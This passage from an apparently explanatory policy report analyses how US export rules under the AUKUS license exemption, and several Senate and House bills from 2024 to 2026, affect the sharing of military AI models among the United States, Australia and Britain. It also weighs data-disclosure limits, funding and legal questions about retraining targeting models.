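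Next the company checks the Excluded Technology List. Its entries on targeting and imaging equipment mainly concern cluster munitions, missile technology and anti-tamper features, so the list probably wouldn't exclude a vehicle-recognition model for a small drone. If the company had built the model for one of the excluded sonar systems, it couldn't use the exemption, even if nothing about the model was classified.

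The company then has to put a value on the files, because a transfer above the thresholds for notifying Congress is ineligible for the exemption. The department lets exporters decide how to value a model, or a conversation about one, but expects them to be consistent. It measures value per shipment instead of over a whole contract, which helps projects that exchange many small updates. The Adelaide firm also may not use the data to manufacture what the rules call significant military equipment.

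If the company ships the files on a drive, it must include a notice that US export law applies. An electronic transfer does not require the notice, because the rule covers only physical items. The company must keep records in both cases.

If the transfer meets every requirement, the company can send the model the same day, and the Adelaide firm can pass it to an authorized British company without US approval. But under the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), military items that a partner produces from technical data sent under the exemption remain subject to American rules on retransfer. If the retrained Australian model is such an item, Australia would need American permission to share it with, say, Japan, however much Australian data went into it.

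The 2025 rule added a second exemption for items that support the three countries' armed forces outside their territory, but only if the item originally left the United States under "a license or other approval". It is unclear whether a model sent under the first exemption could be taken on operations abroad under the second. In 2024 the department called an exemption "a type of other approval", but it read the same phrase in the statute as meaning a written document.

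If the Adelaide firm is not an authorized user, the American company has to apply for a license, or for an agreement if its engineers will help with the retraining. Section 1344 keeps the committee's targets of 30 days for applications related to a government-to-government agreement and 45 days for others. Applications that require notice to Congress have no such target. The State Department refused requests to approve applications automatically after 45 days. It also said it could not guarantee returning or denying applications within 14 days, the deadline Risch had once proposed for some decisions.

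The fast track also covers only exports. If the Australian firm later wants to pass the model to a British company that isn't an authorized user, the targets do not apply to its request. This is a weakness for joint AI work, because the model may be transferred many times after it leaves the United States.

Section 126.4 of the ITAR may offer another solution when the work is for the US government, since it exempts some transfers by or for American agencies. The department mentioned that section as an alternative to licenses for some excluded submarine technology.

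### How much companies use the exemption

More than 700 Australian and British entities had become authorized users by the end of 2025. The State Department compared three months of license requests for the two countries with the Excluded Technology List. It found that the list would have ruled out the exemption for about 18 percent of the requests, and it processed those requests in an average of 16.6 days.

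These figures weaken the claim that the list is the main reason companies still need licenses. In the other 82 percent of requests, the exporter must have needed a license for another reason, such as an unapproved recipient or a large contract, or simply preferred to have one. But a request for a routine spare part counts the same as one for a new sonar model, and the most advanced Pillar II projects seem more likely than ordinary trade to involve technology on the list. The average processing time may also hide a few very slow cases. The department did not report how many transfers had used the exemption, or how many of them involved AI.

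Officials seem to think companies could use the license exemption more. In February 2026 the American and Australian governments exchanged letters confirming that they wanted to "maximize use" of existing exemptions, including sections 126.4 and 126.7. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026), the letters changed no law but clarified how the two defense departments expected the rules to work.

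The AUKUS exemption has also become a model for other allies. On December 3, 2026, Fleet White, the State Department official in charge of arms transfers, cited it while discussing plans for general licenses, which would pre-approve routine transfers to trusted countries such as South Korea. White expected the department to start issuing them in earnest in January, according to The Korea Daily's *ITAR general license* (2026). These licenses resemble the open general license that Risch and Hagerty proposed in 2023, but White said they would cover items of low sensitivity, which would probably exclude a target-recognition model.

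## The committee's later bills, and the dispute over what slows AI cooperation

Since 2024 the committee has considered three AUKUS bills by senators and received another from the House. None of the four mentions artificial intelligence, so each one's effect on AI cooperation would depend on which obstacle it removes.

### Bringing in Japan

In April 2024 the three governments said they were considering work with Japan on Pillar II projects. A month later Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill with Kaine, Risch and Hagerty. The U.S. Senate's *Coordinating AUKUS Engagement with Japan Act of 2024* (2024) would have given the State and Defense Departments 90 days to begin technical talks with Tokyo. American officials would have studied Japan's export controls, including how it enforced limits on selling chip-making equipment to China. A report to Congress would have covered eight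 subjects, including how long American licenses for Japan took and what Japan should reform before sharing in Pillar II's privileges.

The bill would not have admitted Japan or changed any license rule. Its list of Pillar II technologies included space but left out AI, although the Senate Foreign Relations Committee mentioned AI when it announced the bill. The omission probably had no legal effect, because the bill took its formal definition of Pillar II from the 2023 law, which does name AI.

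Romney's bill never left committee, but Congress included a version of it in the defense act for fiscal year 2025. Congress Docket, a bill-tracking site, puts the overlap between the two texts at 83 percent. The State Department's assessment followed on May 30, 2025. According to Bloomberg News' *State Department Sees Japanese Role in US-Australia Defense Pact* (2025), the unreleased four-page document called Japan a "capable participant" and said the country was interested in long-range anti-submarine warfare and autonomous air platforms.

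The AUKUS partners have already tested AI in both fields. But the license exemption still covers only the three countries, so an American company would need separate approval to send a model to Japan. Japan was able to join the underwater test of July 2025 without the exemption, but exchanging retrained models regularly would be harder.

### Passing on what the Pentagon has sold

The 2024 exemption lifted licensing for commercial arms trade, but a government that bought equipment through Foreign Military Sales still needed American consent to pass it on. A British unit could receive a drone from an approved Australian company without American approval, but would need it to borrow an identical drone that the Australian Army had bought through Foreign Military Sales.

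Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Kaine tried to close the gap in June 2025, joined by five more senators from each party. As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *AUKUS Improvement Act of 2025* (2025) would have let the Australian and British governments and authorized users exchange any defense article the United States had sold them. The committee narrowed this to items sold under the exemption or identical to items that qualify for it. Technology on the Excluded Technology List would still need consent.

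The committee made a similar change to the bill's other main provision. The president must notify Congress of certain agreements under which foreign companies make American military equipment or receive technical help with it. Ricketts and Kaine first proposed ending those notices for all agreements in Australia and Britain. The committee's version ends them only for agreements that involve no defense articles outside the exemption.

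The committee approved the bill by voice vote on October 22. The full Senate had already passed its defense bill for fiscal year 2026 on October 9, by 77 to 20, after a deal on amendments that included more flexibility for AUKUS, according to Exchange Monitor's *Senate passes fiscal 2026 NDAA with $32.1 bill topline boost, AUKUS measure* (2025). LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* lists the AUKUS Improvement Act among that bill's titles. The committee's bill went no further than the Senate calendar, but the defense act became law in December.

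In its summary of the final act, the Senate Armed Services Committee says that re-exports and retransfers between the allies no longer need licenses, and that Congress no longer needs notice of items the exemption covers. The second statement is broader than the Foreign Relations Committee's text, which concerned only manufacturing and technical assistance agreements. The difference matters because the State Department has excluded very large sales from the exemption on the ground that Congress still expects notice of them. House members tried again in June 2026 to waive notice of those sales, which suggests that they did not think the new law had already waived it.

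The change to retransfers helps AI cooperation most when a model is built into equipment that a government bought. Suppose the Australian Army bought drones with American recognition software through Foreign Military Sales and wants to lend them to British troops for a trial. Under the committee's text, it could lend them without American consent if the exemption covers the same drones and software. The change would not help with a sonar classifier that falls under the Excluded Technology List.

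The committee's text also authorizes transfers within a company or government to employees who hold other nationalities, if they meet existing screening rules. This could help AI teams that recruit internationally.

### The Pentagon's review

The Trump administration began a review of AUKUS in June 2025, the same month Ricketts and Kaine introduced their bill. In October, Navy Secretary John Phelan said the aim was to improve the original framework and clarify "ambiguity" in it (Wilson 2025, *Senate committee advances AUKUS export control amendment*). President Trump endorsed the partnership the same week. Joe Courtney, a Connecticut Democrat in the House, said lawmakers expected recommendations on the performance of American industry, which suggests a focus on submarine production more than on AI.

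The Pentagon completed the review in December 2025 without publishing it, and the partnership went ahead. Risch, by then the committee's chairman, had sent the AUKUS Improvement Act to the full Senate while the review was still under way.

Democrats also continued to support easier trade within AUKUS after the change of administration. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Read Out* of a June 2026 meeting, Risch and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, the committee's senior Democrat, jointly presented the next AUKUS bill as a way to strengthen American partnerships in the Indo-Pacific. Kaine was more critical of the administration's general approach to allies. "'America alone' will not make us safer or more secure," he said in his office's *Kaine Applauds Committee Passage Of Bipartisan Bills To Strengthen AUKUS*.

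### The House bill on slow decisions

Young Kim, a California Republican, sponsored the ARMOR Act, a House bill to address the remaining delays. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 49 to 2 in July 2025, according to Ripon Advance's *Kim-led ARMOR Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee*. The House passed it on September 2, and the Senate referred it to the Foreign Relations Committee the next day.

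The U.S. House of Representatives' *AUKUS Reform for Military Optimization and Review (ARMOR) Act* would extend the 2023 law's 30- and 45-day targets for deciding export licenses to cover retransfers, brokering and temporary imports within and among the three countries and Canada. This would help an Australian firm that needs permission to pass a retrained model to a British company. As now, the State Department would have to meet the targets only as far as practicable.

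The bill would also require 15 years of annual reports on the fast track, covering the number of licenses issued, the main applicants and the items involved. The reports would not show how long decisions took or how many applications failed, which Congress would need to know to judge whether the process is fast.

Another provision would require the State Department to review the Excluded Technology List every year for five years and every three years after that. The department had already promised yearly reviews, so this requirement may change little by itself. But the ARMOR Act also adds a standard that the list should contain only what statute requires or what the Secretaries of State and Defense decide needs licensing for national security. The second criterion gives the secretaries broad discretion over what stays on the list.

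Kim was also concerned about equipment used outside the three countries. *AUKUS Reform for Military Optimization and Review Act*, a one-page summary from Representative Young Kim's office, explains that the exemption did not cover overseas territories or bases abroad. The bill only urges the president to work with Australia and Britain on this. The State Department has since created a separate exemption for some support to forces abroad.

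In June 2026 Kim offered the whole text again, as an amendment to the House's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) includes the same waiver of notice to Congress. This provision matters most to the Senate committee because its informal power to hold up large commercial sales depends on advance notice.

### Missile rules that also cover drones

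The committee's newest and shortest bill is the U.S. Senate's *UNLOCK AUKUS Act* (2026), which Ricketts and Kaine introduced on June 8, 2026. It would add six words to the Arms Export Control Act to lift, for AUKUS only, the older statutory list's exclusions for three categories of missile technology. The committee approved the bill on June 17. Risch, a co-sponsor, reported it to the Senate without amendment on July 27, according to the U.S. Senate's *Unlocking Next-Generation Licensing and Opportunities for Collaborative Know-how for AUKUS Act* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 3068, would instead delete the three categories from the older list itself.

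These categories come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a non-binding arrangement among 35 countries to limit the spread of missiles and other means of delivering weapons of mass destruction. The regime covers long-range drones as well as rockets, so its categories can also hold back work on autonomy. *Ricketts, Kaine Introduce Bill to Bolster AUKUS Cooperation* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, lists autonomous systems and collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, among the bill's expected beneficiaries. A company could more easily share flight or mission software for such an aircraft if the missile categories no longer excluded it. Sonar models would still be excluded, because the Excluded Technology List covers underwater acoustic equipment separately.

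The sponsors say the change would raise the share of defense goods and technology eligible for license-free transfer from 70 percent to nearly 95 percent. They do not say whether this is a share of value, of licenses or of types of technology. The 70 percent figure also seems inconsistent with the State Department's own count, in which the Excluded Technology List would have ruled out the exemption for only about 18 percent of license requests. Both figures could be right if the sponsors counted types of technology, since types that companies rarely trade account for few license requests.

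Even the 95 percent would depend on the State Department. The bill would end the legal requirement to exclude missile technology, but the department could keep the same items on its list for policy reasons. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet's *Bennet, Ricketts, Kaine, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Bolster AUKUS Cooperation* (2026) reflects this limit, describing the benefit as one for eligible items that are not on the list.

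The annual defense act is the most likely way for the bill to become law, as it was for the two bills before it. Congress was still working on the fiscal year 2027 act in early December 2026.

### Why AI cooperation is slow

All of this legislation is based on the view that American export rules are a large part of what holds Pillar II back. Ricketts spoke in June 2026 of the need to "cut through any remaining red tape". That view has support, particularly for missiles and large drones, where the law still excludes whole categories. The case is weaker for AI. The sponsors of the UNLOCK AUKUS Act said it would benefit the Precision Strike Missile, but they named no AI project that licensing had delayed. On average, the State Department has also processed requests for technology on the list quickly.

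Limits on sharing data may matter more. An exemption lets a company send information without a license, but it does not make the Pentagon release that information. Congress recognized this in 2023, when it told the Pentagon to plan for less use of the NOFORN marking. Under the U.S. Code's *Australia, United Kingdom, and United States (AUKUS) Security Partnership*, the plan also had to cover a special marking for AUKUS information, written rules for sharing it, and the feasibility of hiring more foreign disclosure officers, who decide what an ally may see. Two years later, in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered a framework for revising the Pentagon's disclosure process, which suggests that the earlier plan had not solved the problem.

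Limits on data sharing hinder AI more than most technology because a partner can operate a finished radar without its designers' data but cannot retrain a model without its developers' data. The trials show that the three countries can share data when they decide to, but clearing a set of images for one exercise is easier than continuously supplying data to a system in daily use. The later AUKUS bills do not address this problem, partly because the Armed Services Committee has jurisdiction over the Pentagon.

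Others might blame a lack of money. For fiscal year 2024 the Biden administration requested $25 million for "AUKUS Innovation Initiatives", which supported AI, underwater drones and cyber work. Congress provided half that amount but added $14.7 million for "AUKUS and coalition warfare" at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, so the total slightly exceeded the request. The administration then asked for about $79.8 million for fiscal year 2025, according to Nicastro. Of that, $69.8 million was for new projects, with work planned on AI and two hypersonic efforts. The other $10 million was for a shared computing environment that could handle several levels of classification, which is evidence that data sharing needed work.

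These are tiny sums for the Pentagon. The 2025 request equals less than a hundredth of one percent of the $900.6 billion that the 2026 defense act supports for national defense. But they understate US spending on Pillar II because, as Nicastro points out, ordinary Pentagon programs may pay for AUKUS work without being labeled as AUKUS. Nobody outside government can calculate the total or AI's share of it. More money would not give Australian engineers access to data that the Pentagon refuses to release.

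The agenda may also be too broad. Pillar II began with a long list of technologies and kept growing. In 2024 the partners planned to look at long-range fires, and some analysts wanted to add critical minerals. Nicastro noted that year that Congress could instead ask whether any working group is underperforming or doing work that American forces do not need. The ministers' choice of a single signature project two years later looks like a response to the same worry. Narrowing the agenda does not automatically help AI, which has no stated role in that project. AI is also harder to separate from the other fields than hypersonics is, because the undersea and electronic warfare groups need it too.

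On the public evidence, disclosure rules seem to better explain delays in sharing AI, and license rules delays with missiles and large drones. The committee should be able to test this, because the State Department's AUKUS adviser must report to it every year on problems that any of the three governments has identified and on how license times have changed. The law doesn't require the department to publish those reports.

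### Objections to closer integration

Those who dispute what slows cooperation assume that faster cooperation is desirable, but some critics of AUKUS think it would be destabilizing. Nicastro describes the argument that adding countries such as Japan could provoke a Chinese response and leave the region less secure. Supporters reply that more members would bring more technology and industry, and so strengthen the American position against China. The State Department assessment reported by Bloomberg dealt with Japan's readiness, so it does not settle whether adding members would make the region less secure.

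When the partnership was announced, former Australian prime minister Paul Keating argued that dependence on American equipment would take away Australia's freedom to choose which conflicts to join. Shared AI could deepen that dependence if Australian forces came to rely on models that only Americans could update, or reduce it if Australia could retrain the models on its own data. The effect depends largely on whether Australia receives the training code and data or only the finished model.

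Joint models also raise legal questions. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, obliges Australia and Britain to review whether each new weapon would be lawful to use. The United States never ratified it, although the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. If a British team retrains an American targeting model during an operation and sends it to an Australian drone, the three governments need to know whether the update requires a new review and whether each can accept the others' tests. They also need to agree on what a human operator must approve before the drone strikes.

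None of the four bills addresses human control, the testing of shared models or differences in the law of war. Even the Japan bill, which listed eight subjects for study, including export controls and secrecy, did not cover how Japan tests autonomous weapons. Ricketts, Kaine and Bennet did not raise these matters when they announced the UNLOCK AUKUS Act. Congress has taken up part of the subject in the 2026 defense act, which creates a Pentagon team to oversee and assess AI models and requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys. But the Senate Armed Services Committee lists both as domestic measures and does not mention models that allies have retrained.
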